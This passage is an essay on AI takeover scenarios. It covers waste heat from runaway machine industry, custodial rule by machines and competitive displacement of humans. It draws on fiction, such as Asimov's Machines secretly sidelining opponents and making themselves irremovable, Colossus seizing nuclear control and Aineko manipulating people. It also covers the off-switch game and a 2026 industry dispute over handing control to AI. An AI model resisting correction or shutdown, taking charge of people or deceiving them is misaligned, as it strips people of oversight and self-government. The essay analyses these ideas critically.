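*x* lists the output of each industry. For each unit of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment the industry holds. *I* is the identity matrix. The right side is the output left after supplying those materials and replacements, and the left side is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* that some mix of industries can sustain.

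*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first of Binder's longer articles, puts that rate at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run, so the economy doubles every nine to fourteen months. The calculation allows for costlier mining and construction delays, and it assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. If half the output went to consumption instead, the doubling time would be about 20 months. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* adds more efficient production methods and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

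These changes would take time after a capable AI appears, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in two more.

### What might slow it down

Economists' usual objection concerns the difficulty of producing new ideas. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that knowledge takes resources to produce and that the returns diminish. This is a problem for forecasts that depend on endless invention, but Binder's calculation assumes no research, only an economy that grows by making more of what it can already make.

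Under human control, consumer demand might well run out long before the raw materials did. One reader of Binder's articles accepted that the factories could double but asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another reader answered that arms races have no natural limit, and Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest heavily to avoid falling behind. Demand would not limit a machine with an open-ended goal, because it needs no customers.

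Engineers are more likely to worry about particular bottlenecks:

- **Chips.** Advanced chip factories take years to build and depend on a few very specialised suppliers. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his broad categories could hide a bottleneck.
- **Metals.** An economy ten times larger would need copper from much poorer ore, and copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.
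- **Fuel.** Fourfold growth would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would wreck the climate. At today's costs, a switch to solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.
- **Tasks that only people can do.** If one task in twenty still needs a human, Binder notes, output can grow twentyfold before the shortage of people stops it. He expects somebody to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

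The last of these matters more here than for Binder's argument. Twentyfold growth would transform the world economy, but it takes only a little over four doublings, and the heat from it would be negligible. The tables are good evidence that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, but much weaker evidence that it could keep doing so through a thousandfold expansion, since they describe factories that rely on today's mines and climate.

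### Thirteen doublings

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. For most purposes this heat is negligible, because people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts while the Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. But if power use doubled every year, it would exceed the absorbed sunlight in about 12½ years.

Vinding's *The future of growth* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold a century. Meeting that demand with solar panels would mean covering the whole planet, oceans included, within 400 years, by which time demand would have grown 10,000-fold. An economy that doubles every year grows that much in a little over 13 years.

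The amount of heat that machine industry adds to the Earth depends on its energy source. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, whereas sunlight was already arriving. A solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected, as a dark panel on pale desert does. The calculation below therefore assumes that all the added power comes from a source like fusion.

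As on Mercury, the surface temperature varies with the fourth root of the heat (the Stefan–Boltzmann law). The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C). If industry releases heat *H* on top of absorbed sunlight *S*, and the greenhouse effect raises the surface temperature by the same proportion as now, the warming is

$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1+\frac{H}{S}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]$$

| Doublings | Heat released (watts) | Per square metre | Warming |
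| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 W | 0.2°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 W | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10 W | 3°C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 40 W | 12°C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 320 W | 69°C |

Six doublings therefore look tolerable, but thirteen would raise the average surface temperature to about 84°C. Gray goo spreading on Freitas's 20-month schedule would give off about as much heat as this economy would after nine doublings.

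These figures are probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, which climate scientists expect to cause around 3°C of warming eventually. At that ratio, the 2.5 watts from six doublings would cause about 2°C.

Burning fossil fuels would add to the warming. Carbon dioxide emissions are now roughly 38 billion tonnes a year. If they doubled every year for six years, they would total about 3,500 billion tonnes and warm the Earth by about another 1.5°C.

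The oceans would delay some of the warming, but land would heat up sooner than the sea. Thirteen years of this growth would release about 7.5 × 10²⁴ joules, enough to warm the entire ocean by only 1.3°C if the water mixed perfectly. Because it doesn't, more of the heat would stay near the surface, and if all of it stayed in the top hundred metres, that layer would warm by about 50°C.

### Would the oceans boil?

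Yudkowsky and Soares describe machine industry growing until its waste heat boils the oceans. In an interview with The Great Simplification (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025), Soares argues more generally that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could not survive most transformations because they can live only within a narrow range of conditions.

Boiling the oceans is physically possible. Heating their 1.36 × 10²¹ kg of seawater to 100°C would take about 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules, and boiling all of it away would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to boil the oceans thousands of times over.

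At the power reached after thirteen doublings, industry would take at least a century to heat the oceans to boiling point and about 700 years to boil them away. If the doubling continued, industry would have released enough heat to bring the oceans to boiling point after about 19 years and to boil them away after about 22, but by then it would be releasing roughly a hundred times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or more.

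Water vapour could start the process much earlier. A very humid atmosphere over an ocean can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre to space, and the Earth already absorbs about 235 from the Sun. Another 65 watts, which industry would reach between the tenth and eleventh doublings, would push the planet past that limit. The oceans would then go on evaporating for as long as the extra heat lasted. In that case the planet would warm past the 69°C in the table instead of settling there.

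Boiling the oceans is physically possible, but people would die first. Around the eighth to tenth doubling, harvests would fail over much of the world and outdoor heat would become deadly across large regions. A machine could kill everyone this way with roughly a hundredth to a tenth of the power needed to boil the oceans.

The picture also depends on fusion or on power beamed down from space. Binder prefers solar power, and in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* he designs a very cheap version, a thin plastic film that lasts only a year. Such a system could generate as much energy as it took to make, including its wires and batteries, in about ten days. Covering all the world's land with it would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times what humanity uses now. Growth would stop there, after just over eight doublings, well short of the heat needed to boil water.

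That would be little comfort to people, who would have nowhere left to grow food. They would also get little warning, because the panels would cover only an eighth of the land with three doublings to go, and only half of it with one doubling to go.

How long this takes depends on which estimate of growth is right. If every doubling takes 20 months, thirteen doublings take about 22 years. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings (a middle value in Forethought's range), all thirteen take less than six years. The thirteenth would take about three weeks, close to the limits Binder calculates for his solar film.

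### Moving industry into space

Moving industry into orbit would remove the problem of waste heat, because the heat would radiate straight into space. The energy for the move isn't a serious obstacle. Lifting a kilogram completely free of the Earth takes about 63 megajoules, so even at 10 per cent efficiency, one year of humanity's present power use would launch about a billion tonnes. The first factories need only weigh a tiny fraction of that, because they can copy themselves using material from asteroids or the Moon.

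Boiling oceans are less likely than it appears from the raw numbers, because machines able to heat the Earth that much could almost certainly build elsewhere, with far more room and energy. Staying until the Earth could absorb no more heat would gain them perhaps a few more doublings before they had to leave anyway. A machine with even slight concern for people would have little reason to stay that long, though If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that an AI is unlikely to have any such concern.

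Even a machine that cared a little might not spare the Earth if it were racing a rival. If two AIs or two governments were competing, the side that spared the Earth could fall a doubling behind in production. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

Growth on the ground would also have to stop early enough for a move into space to protect the surface. The first rounds of growth would take place on Earth, where the mines and factories are. A cap of 1 watt of waste heat per square metre would allow about 25 times today's power use, or more than four doublings, which is probably enough to build a large industry in space. Somebody would have to enforce the cap when breaking it was most profitable.

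Power sent back to Earth would count against the cap as well, because beamed energy turns to heat wherever people or machines use it.

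## Machines that keep people safe and in their charge

A machine that cared about people would leave them a planet they could live on, but it might also take charge of them. *Custodial rule* is an arrangement in which machines keep people alive, perhaps in great comfort, and people no longer make the decisions that matter. It differs from ordinary care in how hard it is to refuse. A hospital patient lets doctors decide a great deal but can usually walk out against their advice, and voters can close the hospital. Under custodial rule, a person can't insist on a choice that the machine considers bad for them, and people together can't dismiss the machine. (People could also lose their influence with no ruler at all, as economies and governments stop needing them, but that is a different process.)

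### An order to prevent all harm

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a quiet town and offer to do everyone's work for free. Their instruction is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and almost everything people enjoy carries some risk of harm. The humanoids take over driving and policing, forbid dangerous pastimes, and operate on the brains of people who resist. After a war fought with his discoveries destroyed his planet, their inventor, Sledge, designed them so that nobody could misuse them, which means he can't correct them either. He tries and fails to destroy their central brain from a distance, and they then operate on him, leaving him cheerful and with no memory of having made them. To avoid the same surgery, the main character, Underhill, assures the humanoids at the end of the story that he is happy.

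In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, a supercomputer follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either. When the computer learns how to rewrite physical reality, it abolishes death and gives people almost anything they ask for. People can no longer take real risks or end their lives. Caroline, a main character, spends centuries seeking out violent deaths, and the computer revives her every time. She and the computer's designer eventually argue with it about whether its protection harms people. The argument causes the computer to break down, leaving the two of them on an Earth that seems otherwise empty.

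The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this kind of failure the King Midas problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. Russell has explained mathematically that a machine whose goal depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the others to extremes. If the humanoids give the pleasure of carpentry a weight of zero, for example, then any risk of serious injury, even one in 10,000 a year, is enough reason to forbid it.

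Nobody is likely to write down everything people value with the right weights. Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why this could help. Let *U* be the value to people of something the machine proposes to do. If people know *U* and can veto the proposal, they will allow it only when *U* is positive, and

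$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

where *E* is the machine's expectation. The left side is what the machine expects if it leaves the veto alone. The right side is the best it can do without asking. Suppose it sees a 70 per cent chance that a proposal is worth 10 to people and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average, while letting people decide is worth 7. A machine that was certain would gain nothing from the veto, and the humanoids are certain.

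The result depends on people judging well. If they make the wrong decision a fraction ε of the time, the veto is worth 7 − 13ε, which beats acting alone unless they are wrong more than 46 per cent of the time. But if the machine becomes 95 per cent sure that its proposal is good, it would do better to overrule anyone who errs more than about 10 per cent of the time. Uncertainty therefore protects people well from crude machines like the humanoids, but much less from a machine that knows better than they do, unless that machine also values their right to decide.

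### A good goal and no way back

In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines run the world economy so well that they have ended war and unemployment. The world's elected leader, Stephen Byerley, investigates some small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors on purpose. Some people who oppose the Machines have been ignoring their advice, and the Machines use the errors to remove them from influential jobs. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and they reason that humanity would suffer if anybody removed them. People no longer control where society is heading, and the Machines won't tell them where that is because they think the knowledge would hurt people. Byerley calls this horrible, while Calvin thinks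 it may be wonderful.

The Machines make themselves irremovable without being told to. Like Omohundro's chess robot, they preserve themselves to serve their goal, since weaker Machines would protect people less well. A machine with a good goal has as much reason to resist interference as one with a bad goal, unless its goal includes accepting correction.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain, because an enemy will take a deterrent more seriously if nobody can tamper with it. The computer, built to defend the country and so prevent war, finds its Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it, and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. War ends, but people no longer govern themselves. Nobody can shut Colossus down, and in a 1974 sequel people overthrow it only with help from Mars.

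The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defines *value lock-in* as an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Rulers have often wanted this, but they died and their successors reinterpreted their values. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove both obstacles, because a machine can store its goals digitally and check itself against the record. For example, a machine could keep three copies of a rule and repair them by majority vote. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in any year, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority fails is about one in a hundred million.

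Locking in even good values is dangerous, because people keep discovering serious faults in their own values. A machine that enforced the respectable European opinion of 1700 would have made slavery permanent. A permanent ban on slavery would be good, but protecting a procedure for revising values, while leaving the values themselves open, seems much safer to me than locking in any particular list. A machine that did this would leave the final say with people, so it would no longer be a custodial ruler.

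### Degrees of custody

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and three of them involve different degrees of custody:

| Scenario | Why the machine keeps people | What they still decide | What they make of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zookeeper | For its own purposes, much as people keep pandas | Almost nothing | They know they are captives and resent it |
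| Benevolent dictator | For their happiness | Which of many kinds of community to live in, under strict common rules | They know it rules, and most approve |
| Protector god | For their happiness | Nearly everything, as far as they can tell | Many doubt that it exists |

The humanoids have the dictator's motive, but the world they run is closer to the zoo. Asimov's Machines resemble the protector god, since hardly anyone realises how much they control. People seem to decide more for themselves further down the table, but they don't get a better chance of undoing the arrangement. Under a hidden ruler, they can't organise resistance because, unlike captives, they don't believe there is anything to escape from. The protector god also has to let some preventable disasters happen, because preventing all of them would reveal its existence.

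Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), depict the most attractive version of life among such machines. The Culture is a rich interstellar society whose artificial Minds run its ships and habitats. The Minds follow no fixed instruction. Other Minds design them to enjoy existence and want to understand things, and they count as citizens. Banks explains in his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994) that anyone can propose a vote on anything and that every citizen has one vote. People can also leave, and a large faction does so rather than fight a war.

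The Culture's humans lose their importance. Little would change if they all stopped work tomorrow, and Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, holds this against them. They are formally free to leave, but this freedom depends on the Minds respecting it, because humans could not force the Minds to do so.

### Is a contented but powerless humanity a catastrophe?

The argument that it is can be set out in four premises:

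1. Under custodial rule, people lose the power to shape their future.
2. That power matters, apart from the comforts it might bring.
3. The loss is permanent.
4. Nothing people gain makes up for it.

The first premise holds for humanity as a whole but less clearly for individuals. Most people have never had a noticeable effect on history, and a subject of Tegmark's benevolent dictator could choose among more ways of life than a medieval peasant could. But people would lose their collective power to change the rules.

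Arguments about autonomy give reasons to object to a machine's control over people even if it keeps them safe. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. On this view, a godlike machine protector would dominate people even if it never interfered. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, since they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them.

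That intuition is less reliable than it seems. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay in the simulation. Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine may therefore be attachment to the life people already have. People born into custody might defend it for the same reason, so their approval would be weak evidence that it was good for them.

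The case from welfare is an objection to the second and fourth premises. It is strongest if a good life consists only of pleasant experiences, because a contented humanity would then have lost nothing of value, and custody might be the best outcome available. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, whether custody is good for people depends on how the machine satisfies them, since the humanoids can satisfy anyone by operating on them to change what they want. If achievement and self-direction are part of a good life, welfare is also a reason against custody.

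Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a world where technology can do everything better. People would lose paid work, but Bostrom thinks the deeper problem is that leisure would lose its practical point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their head. He finds several things that would still make life worth living, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people enjoy for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some purposes wouldn't have to be invented, such as honouring a grandparent's memory, which a person can't have a robot do for them.

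Stories about machine custody tend to treat the loss of purpose and the loss of control as one loss. People in full control of obedient machines would face the same lack of necessary work, so loss of purpose is not an objection specific to custody. But custody does remove one purpose that might otherwise survive, which is choosing what kind of society to live in. A machine cannot do this for people who want their society to be one they have chosen.

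The permanence of this custody matters most. If people cannot reverse it, the outcome depends on the machine having been right about human life at the start, whereas a bad but reversible custody would be a serious mistake that they could undo. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Scott Alexander as willing to tell a fully aligned, godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", provided that people have first satisfied themselves that it is aligned, which Teslo doubts they could ever do.

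People can object to permanent rule whether the ruler is human or a machine. Ezra Klein, in an essay for *The New York Times*, asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China the unrivalled superpower. Pressing it would bring Americans wealth, new medicines and freedom from work, but they could never take control back. Someone who would refuse that bargain needs a reason to accept it from an AI. One reason might be fear of something worse. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. Custody would be the lesser catastrophe, but that justifies choosing it only if those are the only two options.

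### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently this was mostly an argument among novelists and philosophers. In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would displace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November he published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. By then critics were calling the idea of letting AI take charge "handoverism".

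In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument, as Mills describes it, is that once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

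Anthropic's rivals base their case on human agency. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He also argued that avoiding a handover means dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, giving human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

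Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the position that Axios had associated with him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei argued that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them applies equally to government by AI. He distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often, though not always, desirable. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" to market themselves while building much the same products.

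The distinction between governing and doing a task is sound, and the car example supports it. A passenger still chooses where to go, regulators can take the cars off the road, and anyone can count the crashes. No comparable record could show that a machine governs well, because people disagree about what governing well means. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks also fit the distinction. He told *The New York Times* in February that society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, but he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily. It describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values. That is close to the job of Asimov's Machines, though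 Amodei did not propose it as a plan.

Some critics were unconvinced. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's statement matches what Amodei has consistently said in public, but argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

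That criticism applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic, since a company can oppose a handover in principle and still move towards one through automation. Amodei said he didn't expect it to be safe to let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He did not say how much autonomy would be too much. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock-market filing.

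## Competition that favours minds unlike ours

People could lose their place in the world even if, unlike under custodial rule, no machine were in charge, and even if none wished them harm. If some minds are better than others at copying themselves, earning or fighting, and their copies inherit the advantage, those minds will come to own a growing share of everything. This process, displacement by selection, could happen even if every machine obeyed the law.

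### From a joke to a forecast

In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the Earth. He answered that people were already building it. Machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and human use took the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, since they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun.

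*Erewhon* describes how competition among people could drive the progress of machines. Its narrator visits a country that destroyed its advanced machines in a revolution, and he translates the book that started it. The book argues that animals progress by struggling with one another, but machines can't, so people struggle for them. Anyone who stops improving machines falls behind competitors who continue. The machines need no desires for this to happen, and each owner is acting sensibly.

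In a letter to Charles Darwin, catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Samuel Butler called his theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". He wanted to show how plausible an absurd claim can sound, and his intended target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He also had a reason to play the theory down, because some critics thought he was laughing at Darwin. The warning about analogies is fair, since comparing a watch to a small animal proves nothing, but the point about competing owners doesn't rest on an analogy.

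A century later the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same forecast in earnest. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. Butler had expected machines to stay kind because they would need that help, so Moravec's forecast removes the protection. Moravec called the replacement of people by machines a genetic takeover, a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with self-copying clay crystals that genes later replaced.

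*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes a way for individuals to join the winners. A robot surgeon simulates a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time, checks each simulation against the living tissue, and then removes the tissue. The resulting upload could think a thousand times faster and make copies of itself. But it would soon start editing itself, putting off boredom to work on longer problems, enlarging its memory, and replacing its own skills with better ones from other minds. Moravec expected individuals to dissolve eventually into temporary combinations of shared fragments, and he liked the prospect. However, this means that someone who uploads to keep up could still disappear gradually through these improvements.

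The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected people to go to war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. In *The Artilect War*, "Cosmists" want to build them, "Terrans" want to stop the Cosmists, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves. The Terrans have to attack before the machines exist, the Cosmists know this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions of people late this century. De Garis gets the death toll by extending a graph of major wars with only three points, the last in 1945, so the estimate is very weak. He argues more convincingly that nobody would stop building, because the industry would be the world's largest and neither the Chinese nor the American defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed a resemblance to Moravec's forecast, in which the machines move into space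 and leave the Earth alone for a while.

### Companies without people in *Accelerando*

The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Charles Stross describes his *Accelerando* as the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to depict a singularity's impact on human life. The book's nine linked stories follow three generations of one family.

Manfred Macx makes his living by giving away profitable ideas. Some strangers who phone him for help turn out to be uploaded spiny lobsters that want to get away from people. He finds them a job crewing an automated factory in space, which sets a precedent for the rights of uploaded minds. Meanwhile, companies are starting to run without people. The divisions of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work, and they create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the tax no longer exists.

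Manfred's daughter Amber escapes her mother by becoming the legal slave of a shell company, and founds a small state near Jupiter. Uploaded copies of Amber and 62 others travel to an alien communications router three light years away, in a ship the size of a drink can. They become trapped in a Matrioshka brain, a set of computers nested around a star. Its builders have vanished, leaving self-aware corporations and scavengers that try to use the newcomers as money.

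Much the same happens at home. The narrator blames humanity's fall on "an attack of self-aware corporations". Companies could already own property, sign contracts and outlive their founders, and once software makes their decisions, they can do so without people. Corporations and uploads dismantle the inner planets to build computers. Capitalism then collapses because a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 allocates resources better than markets do. No one can really take part in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". When the travellers return, they find that they are bankrupt.

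People call the minds that emerge from this competition the Vile Offspring. They are less openly hostile but much stranger than earlier generations of posthumans. Their half-built Matrioshka brain blocks so much sunlight that plants on Earth are starving, and they will soon need the Earth itself as material. They also reconstruct dead people from historical records, run them for unknown reasons, and send them to charities in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. Forming a limited liability company is illegal in these cities, and a leaflet warns new arrivals not to sign contracts with anything running Economics 2.0. The leaflet also tells them that they have never been alive before and can't claim their originals' property.

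Amber stands for election on a plan to flee the solar system and loses. The lobsters then offer the refugees passage on their ships in exchange for work as explorers. In the last story, people live in habitats around a dim star, and the Earth no longer exists.

### Is it a mild story?

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the novel as a story of gradual progress in which many powers balance each other and nobody builds a friendly superintelligence to impose permanent safeguards. It argues that the book is about as hopeful as such a world could plausibly be, and still too hopeful, because a single expansionist group could threaten the refugees' distant homes.

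Stross replied in the comments that the book is "a lot less optimistic" than that. By chapter 8, he wrote, "most of humanity is dead", and the rest are refugees facing a constant flood of machine-made historical figures. The narrator is the family's robot cat, Aineko, a superintelligence that has learned that people are easier to manipulate when it looks like a pet. The people in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons, not survivors. The essayist admitted having missed or forgotten this.

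Chapter 8 is less clear than Stross's summary of it. The narrator counts six billion people, or sixty billion including copies and simulations, and most of those with bodies still live on Earth. The count in the previous chapter was about eleven billion, so nearly half of humanity is missing, rather than most of it. Stross's description fits the end of the process better, because Earth is about to be destroyed and the cities on Saturn hold only a few million people. If Aineko is the narrator, the population figures may also be unreliable, like its cheerful tone.

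Readers who took the narration at face value weren't being careless, even though Stross can settle what he meant. A review in Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* also describes the plot as the human species' "transcendence". On either reading, people have lost all say over the solar system.

The refugees have somewhere to go only because the minds around each star never leave. They stay because communication is fastest near the centre, and a probe returning after years away would find the economy changed beyond recognition. In the LessWrong discussion, the essay's author doubted that every group would stay, since some would rather control an empty star than be poor around a crowded one.

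### Why wages fall to the cost of running a copy

The LessWrong essay also points out that the novel largely ignores Hanson's argument about what happens once every resource has an owner and populations can still grow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson develops this argument for uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations).

Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour, and running a copy of her mind costs $1 an hour, computer included. Whoever owns a copy makes $49 an hour, so owners make more copies. In a standard economic model where capital (land, buildings and machinery) earns a third of all income, adding workers while capital stays the same lowers the wage to

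$$w = 50\left(\frac{L_0}{L}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *L*₀ is the original number of workers and *L* is the current number.

| Workers, compared with the start | Hourly wage | Hourly profit on one more copy | Total wages, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 | $49 | 1 |
| 8 | $25 | $24 | 4 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $4 | 100 |
| 125,000 | $1 | $0 | 2,500 |

Copying remains profitable until there are 125,000 times as many workers, after about 17 doublings. By then the average worker earns a fiftieth of the old wage, though total wages have risen 2,500-fold. After ten doublings, wages no longer cover the food and shelter that a person with a body needs, which cost perhaps $5 an hour.

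Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about ordinary population growth in 1798. His argument didn't hold in the industrial age because raising a worker takes about twenty years, and in that time an economy can add machinery and ideas faster than people. Copying a mind takes only as long as getting another computer. Wages wouldn't fall if the supply of everything else grew as fast as the number of copies, but the supply of land, at least, can't grow that fast.

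Refusing to work for so little wouldn't help much either. If one mind in a million accepts $1 an hour and its copies double every month, they outnumber the other 999,999 in 20 months.

Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and to spend most of their waking hours working. He doesn't think they would be miserable. An em at subsistence can pay for little beyond its computing, but it needn't feel hunger or illness, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost almost nothing. In his scenario, ordinary humans retire. Those who already owned shares or land become rich, while the rest depend on charity. The economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

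Nobody can upload a human brain yet, but the argument about wages applies to any worker that can be copied as a computer file, including today's language models.

Hanson had earlier applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists who settle down to enjoy a new star system fall behind those who turn it into more ships. After enough rounds of colonisation, the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who devoted the most resources to travelling faster and further, whatever the founders of the first colony wanted. These descendants use up much of what they pass through to stay ahead of their competitors.

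### Prosperity with nobody there

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks whether the things that make life worth living would survive competition. People may have evolved humour, art and play partly to show others how fit and clever they are. Minds that could inspect each other's code would not need such displays and could save the time spent on them.

Bostrom also imagines uploads that buy skills as modules. An upload might start with an arithmetic module that works better than its own neurons did, then buy others for language and planning. If the cheapest version of every skill works without conscious experience, the most competitive minds will end up with none. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the extreme case "a Disneyland without children", a society far richer and more inventive than ours in which nobody is conscious.

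This could happen only if an efficient mind can do without consciousness, and nobody knows whether one can. Animals became conscious under fierce competition, which suggests that consciousness either is useful or accompanies something that is. But evolution could only modify existing brains, while engineers can start from scratch, and a pocket calculator outperforms any mathematician at long division without any sign of consciousness. Stross leaves it open whether the Vile Offspring feel anything.

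It also depends on competition being harsh enough to remove everything that gives no competitive advantage. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) explains how that could happen even if everyone involved hates the result. In its example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all the profits. Filters solve the problem for $300 a month per farm, leaving each farm with $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every other owner has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they all earn nothing.

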